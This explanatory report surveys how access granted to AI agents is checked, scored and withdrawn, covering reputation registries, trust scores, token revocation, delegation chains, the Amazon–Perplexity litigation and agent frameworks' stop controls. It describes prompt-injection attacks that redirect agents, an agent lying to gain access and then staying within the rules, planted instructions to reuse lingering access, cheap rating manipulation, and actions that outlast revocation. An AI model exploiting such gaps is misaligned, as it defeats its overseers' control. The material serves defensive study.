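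Detection worked less well on the 310 real cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 cards that people had judged suspicious or malicious, but also 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the benign cards. Most real cards are benign, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. A grantor could use these warnings to decide which agents to examine more closely, but refusing every flagged agent would turn away many honest ones.

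Even a checker that never misjudged a card could not show how the agent will behave later. The two readers labelled the text and did not test the services behind it. A provider can publish an accurate card, pass the check and then misbehave once it has the work, or edit the card the next day. A grantor can detect edits by keeping a copy of the card it relied on and comparing it with the current one, but it has to monitor the agent to learn how it behaves.

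### Reputation as a substitute for checking

Reputation seems to offer evidence of how an agent has behaved, which a signature does not. ERC-8004, which launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, has a registry for identities and another for feedback from clients. Its design also includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had deployed it on the main networks by mid-May.

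*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* draws on every registration and piece of feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, along with the files these records link to and related payments. The dataset contains 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
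| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A service endpoint is an address where other programs can reach the agent. The study's abstract calls these endpoints "live", but the analysis counted endpoints that the files declare, so the share of working agents could be lower still. Many registrations were empty placeholders, and on Ethereum 53% had no link to a file.

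Sybil identities appear independent, but one party controls them. The researchers could not observe who controlled each reviewer's wallet, so they inferred it by tracing the account that first sent the wallet money and grouping wallets with a common source. This method can produce false links, because a currency exchange that pays out withdrawals from one account might connect customers who have never met. That explanation is hard to apply to some groups, such as one on Base in which a single operator funded 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. This pattern is strong evidence of manipulation, but a shared funding source alone is weaker evidence against any particular reviewer.

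Scores are easy to fake because the registry has few checks on ratings. An agent's owner cannot rate it directly but can open a new wallet and rate it from there. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no proof of payment or link to a task.

There is also no practical limit on the size of a rating, so a single rating can move an agent's average to any value. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one further rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but the median agent would still need only one extra top rating to reach an average of 90. That rating would cost about a quarter of a cent on Base, while the median agent with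 traceable payments had received 70 cents.

A grantor should not give an unknown agent access based on its average score in this registry. These results don't rule out using reputation in general, and the standard includes a warning against averaging ratings from unknown reviewers. A grantor could count only ratings from reviewers it knows who can prove they paid for the service. It could also use the median rating, which a single extreme value barely changes. Few agents would then have much of a score, but this would more accurately reflect what is known about them. The grantor's own record of working with an agent is even better evidence, because strangers can't add to it.

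### Trust that changes during use

An ordinary token reflects how much the grantor trusted the agent when the token was issued, and it stays in force until it expires or someone revokes it. A short lifetime only limits how long a mistake can last. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026, *AGENTCAP*) built and tested AgentCap, a system that combines short-lived permissions with a trust score that changes as the agent works.

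Under AgentCap, the agent needs a permission for each tool it uses. In the sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. Before issuing this permission, the system checks the request against written rules. Under one rule, it checks whether the recipient's name is supported by the user's instructions or another trusted source, or appears only in untrusted material the agent has read.

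Each agent's trust score starts at 0.8. An anomaly is either a refused request or an action that the surrounding system labels abnormal. Each anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, while each normal action raises it by 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three anomalies in a row lower the starting score to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second anomaly and loses all its permissions after the third.

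Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks in which planted text tries to redirect an agent.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
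| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

In tests without attacks, AgentCap lowered agents' task completion rate by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. These figures come from one run of each condition, so small differences may be chance.

These are good results for AgentCap as a whole, but they don't show how much the changing trust score contributed, because the main tests never ran the rules without it. The rules may account for most of the benefit. A smaller test of one staged scenario does show the weakness of relying on expiry alone. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, whereas a token with only a time limit and a call limit let eight calls through before it ran out. All these tests involved agents that an attacker misled after they received access. An agent that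 lied to get access might know the rules and stay within them until it reached its goal.

Agent-ZTA, Khan and Syed's design, extends the idea to chains of delegation. It separates the permissions an agent received from those it can use now, and the agent can never use more than it received. If an outside monitor reports that agent A's security has deteriorated, the policy might let agent C, further down the chain, keep reading a file but not write to it. A problem at C can also affect the agents above it, but only for work that depends on C. The system can put that branch of the work into a "jail" mode, in which agents might only be allowed to read approved diagnostic material, while unrelated branches continue as before. If a required security report is missing or out of date, the system refuses the request.

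Khan and Syed support the design with formal arguments and worked examples. They ran no experiments, so there is no basis for saying whether it stops more attacks than AgentCap or interrupts honest work less. The design also relies on the outside monitor to detect compromised agents.

### Wrongful withdrawal

A system that restricts agents in response to bad news will sometimes restrict them by mistake. AgentCap's lost tasks are one measure of the harm this does. Its trust score could add to that harm. If an honest agent makes one badly formed request, the refusal counts as an anomaly and lowers the agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56. By the formula above, the agent then needs 79 normal actions to return to 0.8. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single mistake could stop the agent from paying bills for a long time. An agent that has lost all its permissions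 can't perform the normal actions that would raise its score, so a person would have to restore it.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings for the trust score and report that none blocked a legitimate request. Each trial included only one such request, so this is weak evidence about how the settings would perform over a long working day.

False accusations are another risk. If a grantor automatically withdraws access when an agent's ERC-8004 score falls, any competitor can trigger the withdrawal for a few cents or less. A competitor could also plant text that leads an AgentCap agent to make forbidden requests, and three refused requests in a row would shut the agent out.

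Flagged reviewers sometimes lower agents' scores. On BNB Smart Chain, among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, flagged ratings lowered the average score by a median of 9.1 points. This need not be sabotage, since 73% of the ratings from one large group of reviewers there were 70, apparently from a template. But an agent that loses work because of its score is harmed whether or not the reviewers intended it.

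Ending an agent's grants after every update, even a harmless one, may also make agents less safe, because it gives developers a reason to put off security fixes. Zhang and Zhang's list of permitted changes would reduce this problem, as long as the grantor includes routine fixes.

The release agent's company could have made such a mistake too. It learned of the fraud from a phone call, and the caller's claim to be the supplier was as unverified as the agent's. A competitor could have made the same call to stop a genuine release. The company should suspend the token and the access to records at once, then call the supplier back on a number it already has. If the caller was lying, the suspension will have caused a short delay, although stopping an installation halfway can also do damage. How much a suspension prevents depends on how quickly services act on it and whether an action is already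 past its commit point.

Reducing a grant's scope makes sense when only part of what the agent claimed is in doubt, as in the earlier case of a genuine agent with a half-finished migration. If the company instead doubts the agent's latest software update, it can let the agent prepare a release but have an employee install it.

An agent's owner should also be able to appeal a withdrawal, and needs to know the reason for it to do so. AgentCap records the reason for every refusal and returns it to the agent, which can then try a permitted alternative. That helps with simple mistakes, but an owner who disputes an accusation needs a person to look at the evidence. ERC-8004 lets anyone reply to a rating, but only the reviewer can revoke the rating, so a false one still counts towards the average after the agent's owner replies.

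The company should use the same record of claims to decide whether to restore access as it used to withdraw it. If the supplier confirms both the agent and the release, the company can restore the token for the rest of that release, and the agent should not have to earn back trust it lost to a false accusation. The confirmation does not cover the claim that the migration is finished, so the company should still check the new system before it pays. It should also issue the restored access as a new version of the grant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends recording which version authorised each operation, so the company can distinguish the agent's actions before the suspension from those after it.

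## How is an agent's access withdrawn, and how soon does that take effect?

When the real supplier calls, the company suspends the release agent's token. The agent can keep presenting its copy, so the suspension works only if services refuse it. Some services look up the agent's permission on every request and would refuse the next one, but others examine only the token and might accept it until it expires.

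### Five ways to end access

In the most direct method, the service keeps a list of who may do what and checks it on every request. Once the grantor deletes the agent's entry, the agent's next request fails. This method suits a company that runs both the list and the service. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, argue that tokens scale better in open systems with many short-lived agents. A service can accept a valid token from an agent it has never listed.

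To withdraw a token, the grantor has to reach the service that issued it. Under RFC 7009, the internet standard for revoking OAuth tokens, an application sends a token to the issuer, which invalidates it. The standard is mainly for applications giving up tokens they no longer need, and an application cannot use it to revoke another application's token. A grantor can't expect an agent it distrusts to make this request, so the grantor needs its own way to instruct the issuer, such as an administrator's page. It should also revoke the agent's refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent could otherwise exchange for new access tokens.

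Revocation changes the issuer's records, but many services do not check those records. A signed token contains its own scope and expiry time, and the service verifies the signature offline with the issuer's public key, which it already has. Revocation does not change the token, so it still passes this check. Subramanian and Sengupta describe revocation in this case as "extremely hard or even impossible".

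The service can instead check with the issuer whether the token is still valid, using the RFC 7662 standard. A withdrawal then takes effect at the next request, but every request has to wait for the issuer's answer. If the issuer is unreachable, the service must either refuse all agents, including honest ones, or accept tokens it cannot check.

Short-lived tokens are a compromise between withdrawing access immediately and checking with the issuer less often. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest a lifetime of about five minutes, after which the agent has to ask for a new token and the issuer can refuse. If an agent makes 30 requests a minute, a service that always asks the issuer sends it 30 queries a minute. With five-minute tokens, the issuer makes only one check per 150 requests, and a brief outage at the issuer may go unnoticed, but the agent might make up to 150 requests after the withdrawal.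 A service can also ask the issuer and reuse each answer for a minute, which saves fewer queries but limits the delay to a minute.

In the last method, the issuer tells services about a withdrawal as soon as it happens. The OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages for this, such as a notice that a session has ended. Services can then check tokens offline and still refuse a withdrawn one, provided the message arrives and they act on it.

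A grantor can use different methods for different permissions. The company could reasonably require an online check before each change to live software and rely on expiry to end access to public documentation.

### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window has up to three parts. The grantor takes some time to find out that a grant has become unjustified, which is the detection delay *D*. The withdrawal then takes time *S* to spread to the issuer and to any services that listen for it. After that, some services may still accept the token without asking anyone, for a remaining time *R*. The window is therefore

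*D* + *S* + *R*

and an agent that takes *v* actions a minute can take up to *v*(*D* + *S* + *R*) actions during it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest a similar budget for the part after the grantor acts, which is the agent's rate multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the spreading time. Using the full lifetime covers the worst case, in which the issuer renewed the token just before the withdrawal reached it.

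At 30 actions a minute, an agent with 50 minutes left on its token can take 1,500 more actions, while one with 5 minutes left can take 150. The table applies the whole formula to the release agent, whose fraud the company discovered after 20 minutes. It assumes the withdrawal takes one minute to spread.

| How services check the token | Detection | Spreading | Accepted unasked | Window | Actions at 30 a minute |
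|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the issuer every time | 20 min | 1 min | 0 | 21 min | 630 |
| Offline, five-minute tokens | 20 min | 1 min | Up to 5 min | Up to 26 min | Up to 780 |
| Offline, one-hour token | 20 min | 1 min | 39 min | 60 min | 1,800 |

Most of the benefit comes from replacing the one-hour token. After that, how soon the fraud is detected matters much more than the choice of method. Shortening the tokens from five minutes to one would prevent at most 120 actions, but detecting the fraud ten minutes sooner would prevent 300. These numbers count the actions an agent could take and don't measure damage, since one bad installation can do more harm than a thousand file reads.

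Short token lifetimes limit how long an agent keeps its access only if the issuer checks before each renewal that the grant is still in force. Without that check, an agent whose five-minute tokens renew automatically for a day has the same access as an agent with a 24-hour token. At one action every two seconds, it could take 43,200 actions in that time.

Even that check detects only a withdrawal the grantor has already made. Nobody withdrew the release agent's token in its first 20 minutes, so the issuer would have renewed it each time. A better check would test the claim behind the grant, for instance by confirming the agent's identity with the supplier's own system. That would have exposed the fraud at the first renewal, 15 minutes before the supplier's phone call.

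### Confirming that a withdrawal has worked

A grantor may believe a withdrawal has taken effect when it hasn't. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with Keycloak, an open-source access server that can send CAEP messages. The test system had eight gateways, programs that decide which of an agent's tool calls to let through. Keycloak sent each withdrawal to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways.

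The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the message, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery, but the gateways never received the message. They let through all the calls routed to them, 112 of the 225 in total, and each of those 112 changed a file or a database. The result was identical in all 30 rounds and in another 30 rounds on a separate set of machines. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call.

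Just under half of the calls got through because of how the researchers divided calls between the gateways, so that share doesn't indicate how often such connections fail in practice. The experiment does show that an acknowledgement is poor evidence that a withdrawal is complete. Until the receivers store the message, the records look the same whether or not the gateways later receive it, so a monitor that relies only on those records can't distinguish the two cases.

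Liu, Yu and Zhang count a withdrawal as complete only when every known gateway has confirmed that it now refuses the agent and an independent check finds no forbidden changes during a set period. They tested this rule on eight staged cases, only one of which was a complete withdrawal. Treating a stored message as proof of completion gave false assurance in all seven incomplete cases, and relying on the gateways' confirmations alone did so in five. The full rule gave no false assurances, but they designed both the rule and the cases. The rule also cannot cover a gateway that nobody has registered.

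They also tested the fault on a working agent, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini and handled ten file and database tasks, twice each. When the withdrawal reached the gateways, all 31 of the agent's further calls failed. When it did not reach them, the agent made 344 more calls and 145 changes. Withdrawing an agent's permission does not by itself stop the agent, which may not learn of the withdrawal until a service refuses its call.

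Services can collect messages from Keycloak instead of waiting for them, and this worked in a test. But a later collection would not repair the fault in the main experiment, because Keycloak stops making a message available once a receiver has acknowledged it. For collection to work as a backup, the issuer would have to keep the message pending until the gateways confirmed it.

Repair also requires extra traffic. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways in which 20% missed direct messages, regularly checking a shared log wrongly let through about 51 calls per gateway, while an independent repair route let through fewer than one. The repair route used about eight messages per gateway instead of six. When half the gateways missed direct messages, it exceeded the message limit the researchers had set in advance.

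The company should ask each service that can change live software to confirm that it no longer accepts the release agent's token. Until a service confirms this, the company should assume the token still works there and, if the risk justifies it, pause all deployments through that service.

### Removing a permission when a subtask ends

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that removes a coding agent's permission as soon as the subtask that justified it ends. Someone first writes a contract for the task. The contract lists the files and commands the agent may use from the start, what else it may request, and which events end each extra permission.

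In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test. When the change affects a second file, the agent requests access, and PORTICO checks the request against the contract and issues a temporary credential for that file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the credential and removes it from the options the agent sees. The agent may remember the file's name but can no longer open it. PORTICO denies a request for unrelated packaging notes because the contract doesn't allow it.

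PORTICO ends or extends a permission only on evidence from outside the language model, such as a test that PORTICO itself ran, a signal from the software managing the work, or a person's decision. The agent's own report that it has finished a subtask does not count. This removes most of the delay in detecting that a subtask is finished. PORTICO also checks the credential on every call, so a withdrawn credential is refused the next time the agent uses it.

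Santos-Grueiro tested the removal step by comparing PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never took permissions back. Both completed the task in all ten runs. The agent then tried to read the temporary file again. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, and the other system allowed all ten.

That result was almost certain because the comparator lacked the one feature being tested. It confirms that the mechanism works and that the agent could still finish these tasks after the permission was removed, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would misuse leftover access. The test was also very small, and its repeated runs mainly check reproducibility rather than add independent evidence. A follow-up with a live model used six cases in which planted instructions told the agent to reuse old access to write a file, alter version-control data or contact an outside server. PORTICO stopped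 all six, while the comparator let them through.

Removing permissions can interfere with legitimate work. On a broader set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed list of permissions. In the main test on real software projects, agents completed all 14 tasks under every system. In supplementary tests, however, they completed 31 of 42 tasks under PORTICO and all 42 under a version that kept permissions for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no way to reopen it, and some agents didn't ask for it again. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write, which could decide whether companies use such a system.

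### Withdrawal through a chain of agents

An agent that delegates work creates more credentials for the grantor to keep track of. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a user planning a holiday gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a $5,000 budget. Atlas then permits a flight agent called Skyway to hold up to $1,500 worth of tickets. Skyway's token derives from Atlas's and refers back to it, and an airline can check that each step narrowed the permission.

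Allowing permissions only to shrink along the chain limits what Skyway can do, but it doesn't end Skyway's access. If the user withdraws Atlas's permission, Skyway's token still has a valid signature and an unspent limit, so the airline has to follow the references back up the chain and check whether each token has been revoked. The user can then stop every agent in the chain by revoking one token, though each additional link adds a check, which adds delay. The design is a proposal, so there are no measurements of how long these checks would take with real services.

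With the chain, withdrawal can also be a normal part of the work. Skyway's first token lets it hold a seat but not buy one. After the user approves the whole trip, Atlas revokes that token and issues another that permits the purchase for a more precise amount. If the user changes the plan instead, Atlas revokes the token and issues one with new limits.

Delegation chains are more complicated when agents share a helper. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate to the same document agent, which delegates to a translation agent at another company. If the scheduling agent then withdraws its delegation, should the document agent stop working?

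Liu, Yu and Jiang answer this with VERA, the design mentioned earlier in which a shared agent keeps its access while one independent chain of permission remains. They treat agents as points in a network *G* and delegations as arrows between them. An agent has authority if a path of valid arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the user. When a grantor withdraws delegation *e*, the agents that lose authority are

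*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

where reach(*G*) is the set of agents that some path reaches and the backslash means "except for". In other words, an agent loses authority only if every path to it used the withdrawn delegation. The document agent therefore keeps working for the billing agent, and so does the translator.

Two simpler rules give the wrong answer. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop both agents even though billing still needs them. Following the chain only within one company's records can withdraw too little. If billing had never been involved, the translator should lose its authority, but under this rule it would not, because the translator belongs to another company.

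The researchers ran 25 workflow set-ups 20 times each in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, and replayed withdrawals on the records of those runs. In 320 cases, an agent had a second valid source of authority. VERA preserved the agent's access in all of them, while the rule that cuts off everything below preserved it in none. The rule confined to one company missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another company. VERA's perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers used its own definition to judge which answers were correct. The other rules' failures are more informative, since 13 of the 25 set-ups contained a shared agent. But the researchers designed those set-ups, so the proportion in real companies could be quite different.

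When several delegations are withdrawn at once, the system has to remove them all before it looks for surviving paths. If scheduling and billing both withdraw and the system checks each withdrawal separately, it will find each time that the document agent still has the other source, and the agent will keep its access without any valid source. In about 21% of the sampled sets of withdrawals in randomly generated networks, this mistake left at least one agent with authority it should have lost.

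Whether an agent should keep its access through a second grantor depends on why the first one withdrew. If scheduling no longer needs documents, billing has no reason to change anything. But if scheduling discovers that the document agent lied about who runs it, billing probably relied on the same lie. VERA would keep the agent active until billing also withdraws, so scheduling needs to warn billing. Liu, Yu and Jiang accept that revoking an agent entirely is appropriate in some cases, such as a stolen key. Their rule also doesn't fit a grant that requires two approvals, where losing either one should end access. And VERA only determines who should lose authority; another system has to communicate that decision, which can fail, as the gateway experiment showed.

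### Who may withdraw access?

In VERA, the party that made a delegation is the one that can withdraw it. With ordinary accounts, it is less clear who can withdraw access, because a user, an employer and a platform may each have a claim to decide.

The case for letting the user withdraw access is the simplest, since an agent that acts for someone should stop when that person says so. If the account belongs to an employer, the employer must also be able to end the agent's access without the employee's help, for example after the employee leaves. This is straightforward if the agent has its own credential, but not if it uses the employee's password.

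The platform is the hardest case, because it may want to exclude an agent that the user wants to keep. *Delegation Rights* compares three arrangements in an economic model. If platforms can exclude any agent, users and developers have less reason to invest in agents that a platform might block later. If users alone decide, developers may neglect risks to the platform or other people. The third arrangement protects agents that meet requirements for security, user authorisation and record-keeping, and lets platforms exclude the rest. It does best in the paper's simulations under some conditions, but these use illustrative numbers and don't estimate the effects on any real platform.

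This question is before a US court in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which is still undecided. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 a federal judge in California narrowed Amazon's amended suit but let its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block active agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar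 California law. In March 2026, the trial court temporarily banned the agent from Amazon's site.

An appeals court overturned the ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the hacking law applies to whoever gains entry to a computer. On the evidence so far, the user gained entry, using the agent as a tool, and Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September after a further request from Amazon.

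Amazon had some reason to expect a different result. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) cites a 2016 decision by the same appeals court that let Facebook revoke a third party's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. Smith noted that the court in that case had assumed, without examining the point, that the third party itself entered Facebook's computers. He also limited the new ruling to the facts before the court, and the result might change if Perplexity turned out to exercise more control over the agent.

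The ruling explicitly leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service with users and doesn't oblige it to admit agents. Amazon has since relied on those terms. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon filed its amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would be consistent with the August ruling, which depended on who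 was using Amazon's site.

Even a platform with a clear legal right to exclude an agent has to recognise it first. Comet's agent works inside the customer's logged-in session, so Amazon has no separate agent token to revoke. Amazon can try to detect the agent, as it evidently did with Muse, which Amazon says doesn't identify itself while browsing. If detection fails, ending the session would also lock out the customer.

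Closing the Muse app may not stop the agent from logging back in to a customer's account. Amazon says that Muse appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that it keeps them in secure storage where the agent can use them without seeing them. Either way, a customer who stops using Muse should delete the stored login or change the password.

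## Why can an agent's actions take effect after its access has ended?

Ending an agent's access stops it from making new requests, but does not stop work it has already handed to another service. Suppose that at minute 18, before the real supplier called, the release agent had also put a second installation into the company's deployment queue, to run at minute 45. The company could revoke the token at minute 20, confirm that every service now refuses it, and still see unknown software go live 25 minutes later.

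The exposure window closes when the agent can no longer use its token, so it doesn't cover this delay. The queued job can still run because it doesn't need the token again. If the company knows that the job exists, it can delete it until the commit point, after which the deployment system can no longer stop the installation.

Besides queued work, an agent can leave behind a timer, a reservation, a sub-agent with its own credential, or an operation that another company's service has accepted but not yet carried out. Any of these can outlast the agent's access.

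### One queued job, step by step

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case much like this one, in which three reassuring signals are all correct and the agent's action still takes effect after its access has ended.

At minute 20, the company asks the service that runs the agent's task to cancel it, and the service acknowledges the request. In the same minute, the company revokes the token, and every service confirms that it refuses the token. At minute 22, the agent's process exits. None of this affects the job, which is stored in the queue on a different machine. At minute 45, a deployment worker, the program that carries out queued jobs, picks it up. The worker uses its own credential and doesn't check the agent's, so it installs the software.

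| Signal | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The task service acknowledges a cancellation | It received the request and may have acted on it | Queued jobs and sub-agents continue |
| Services refuse the token | Nobody can use that token there | Services finish work they have already accepted |
| The agent's process exits | One program has stopped | Timers, queues and remote tasks continue |
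| One service reports no pending work | That service has nothing left to do | A message from another service arrives later |

The cancellation methods in common agent protocols don't guarantee that a task will have no further effects. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client cancels a request by sending a notification that the request should end, and support for cancellation is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an extension for longer jobs, has its own cancellation method, which Zhu and Wang describe as cooperative. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling tasks under the Agent2Agent protocol, a client should expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. The task could still have effects after the updates stop, and the lack of updates could make those effects harder to notice.

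Zhu and Wang think these modest promises are reasonable, since remote work may have passed its commit point before the request arrives. The acknowledgement therefore doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

### What happens when an operator presses stop

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's steps and provides controls for pausing and stopping them. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested those controls in six frameworks against what an operator would expect of them:

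- While an agent waits for approval, no action that needs approval happens.
- A rejected action never happens.
- Resuming an agent does not repeat an action that it has already completed.
- Once the operator sees that a run has stopped or timed out, nothing further from it takes effect.

The frameworks don't formally guarantee this. Khan inferred the expectations from the controls' names, the documentation and practical guides, and leaves open whether each gap is a bug or a design choice. The tests used small fixed programs without a language model, so the results reflect how the frameworks behave, not what a model decides.

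| Framework | Another action runs during an approval pause | A completed action repeats on resuming | An action lands after cancellation | An action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
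| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | The action finishes before CrewAI reports the timeout |

The approval fault arises because frameworks run several branches of work at once. When one branch pauses for approval, an action on another branch still goes ahead. That action finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject it, so even an instant rejection comes too late.

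Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to find the limits of this fault. All 577 actions that ran alongside the approval request in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. Approval therefore held back the actions that a developer had placed after it, but an operator may wrongly believe that it pauses everything else too.

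The cancellation fault is more like the queued job. Python can interrupt some tools while they wait for a reply, but it can't interrupt a tool running on a separate thread, which finishes even though the operator sees that the run has ended. In LangGraph.js, even tools that were waiting for a reply finished after cancellation. Whether cancellation works therefore depends on a detail of the tool that the operator doesn't see.

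A more robust engine solves only part of the problem. Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, which records each completed step in a long-running workflow. Completed actions did not repeat after a restart, but another action could still run while the workflow waited for approval. This behavior is consistent with Temporal's documentation.

### How often models run into the approval fault

Khan next connected four real models to LangGraph and ran each one 100 times on each of three tasks. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause. This happened in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. These counts cover only approval pauses, so they don't measure how often work still arrives after a cancellation.

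The fault occurred every time a model requested the sensitive action together with a harmless lookup. This was predictable because the test program put the pause and the sensitive action on neighbouring branches. How often models make such combined requests matters more, but Khan chose the three tasks because they tended to produce them.

In everyday tasks, models rarely requested a harmless lookup together with a change that needed approval. On τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, GPT-4o and Claude made 71 sets of requests that included such a change, and none also included a harmless lookup. The models tended to look up several things at once and then make changes one at a time. GPT-4o combined two changes in nine of its 52 sets, while Claude never did.

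The models usually make changes one at a time, but the frameworks don't require it. When Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks with two independent actions each, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both actions together in all 500 runs. Tasks that need several changes are fairly common, at least in τ-bench, where the reference solutions make two or more in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. Models newer than the ones tested might combine actions more or less often.

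Khan also found 13 public reports of such failures from users and developers. Six concerned repeated work on resuming, five concerned approvals, and two concerned cancellation, including a LlamaIndex job that ran to completion after its run had ended. None of the five approval reports describes an action that took effect during a pause, so evidence from ordinary use is weaker for the approval fault than for the other two. However, an operator might never notice that an action had gone ahead early.

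### A gate outside the framework

Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each tool action immediately before it happens. SoundGate holds an action until someone decides on it and keeps blocking an action that someone has rejected. It lets each action through only once and blocks everything from a cancelled run. The framework still runs things at the wrong time, but SoundGate now blocks tools that try to act late.

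With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. The gate also blocked the faults that Khan had reproduced in each of the six frameworks. In 20 τ-bench episodes, it let through all 20 legitimate changes and typically added about a thousandth of a second to each.

These results depend on every consequential action going through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool acts as it did before. Khan's partial remedy is to have the operating system block all of a tool's network connections except the one to the gate. The forgotten tool then fails with an error, which somebody will probably notice. Developers must also give an action the same identifier on every attempt, or the gate can't detect repeats. Tools must not act when the gate is unreachable, so an outage also stops legitimate work.

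Whether SoundGate would have stopped the queued installation depends on where the company put it. A gate only on the agent's own tools would have let the agent add the job at minute 18, because nobody had cancelled anything yet, and would not have checked the installation at minute 45. If the deployment worker also had to check with the gate, and the job still carried the identifier of the agent's run, the gate would have refused the installation. The company needs a check at the last service that can stop the action.

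### Checking permission at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, sets out what that last check should require. Under the rule, which the paper calls commit-time authorisation, a service may make a change only if it finds a complete and current justification for that exact change. The service checks this in the same indivisible step as the change itself, so permission cannot end in between. A justification has to meet five conditions:

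| Condition | What it would mean for the queued installation |
|---|---|
| A live grant | The release agent still has permission for this installation |
| Current facts | The live software is still the version that the approver saw |
| Completed dependencies | Any tests that had to finish first have finished |
| An exact match | The worker is about to install the approved file on the approved system |
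| An eligible path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this job |

At minute 45 the installation would fail the first condition, because the company had withdrawn the grant 25 minutes earlier.

All five conditions must hold within one justification. In the paper's example, an agent wants to update a ticket. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version. Later, approval 4 is revoked while approval 3 remains live.

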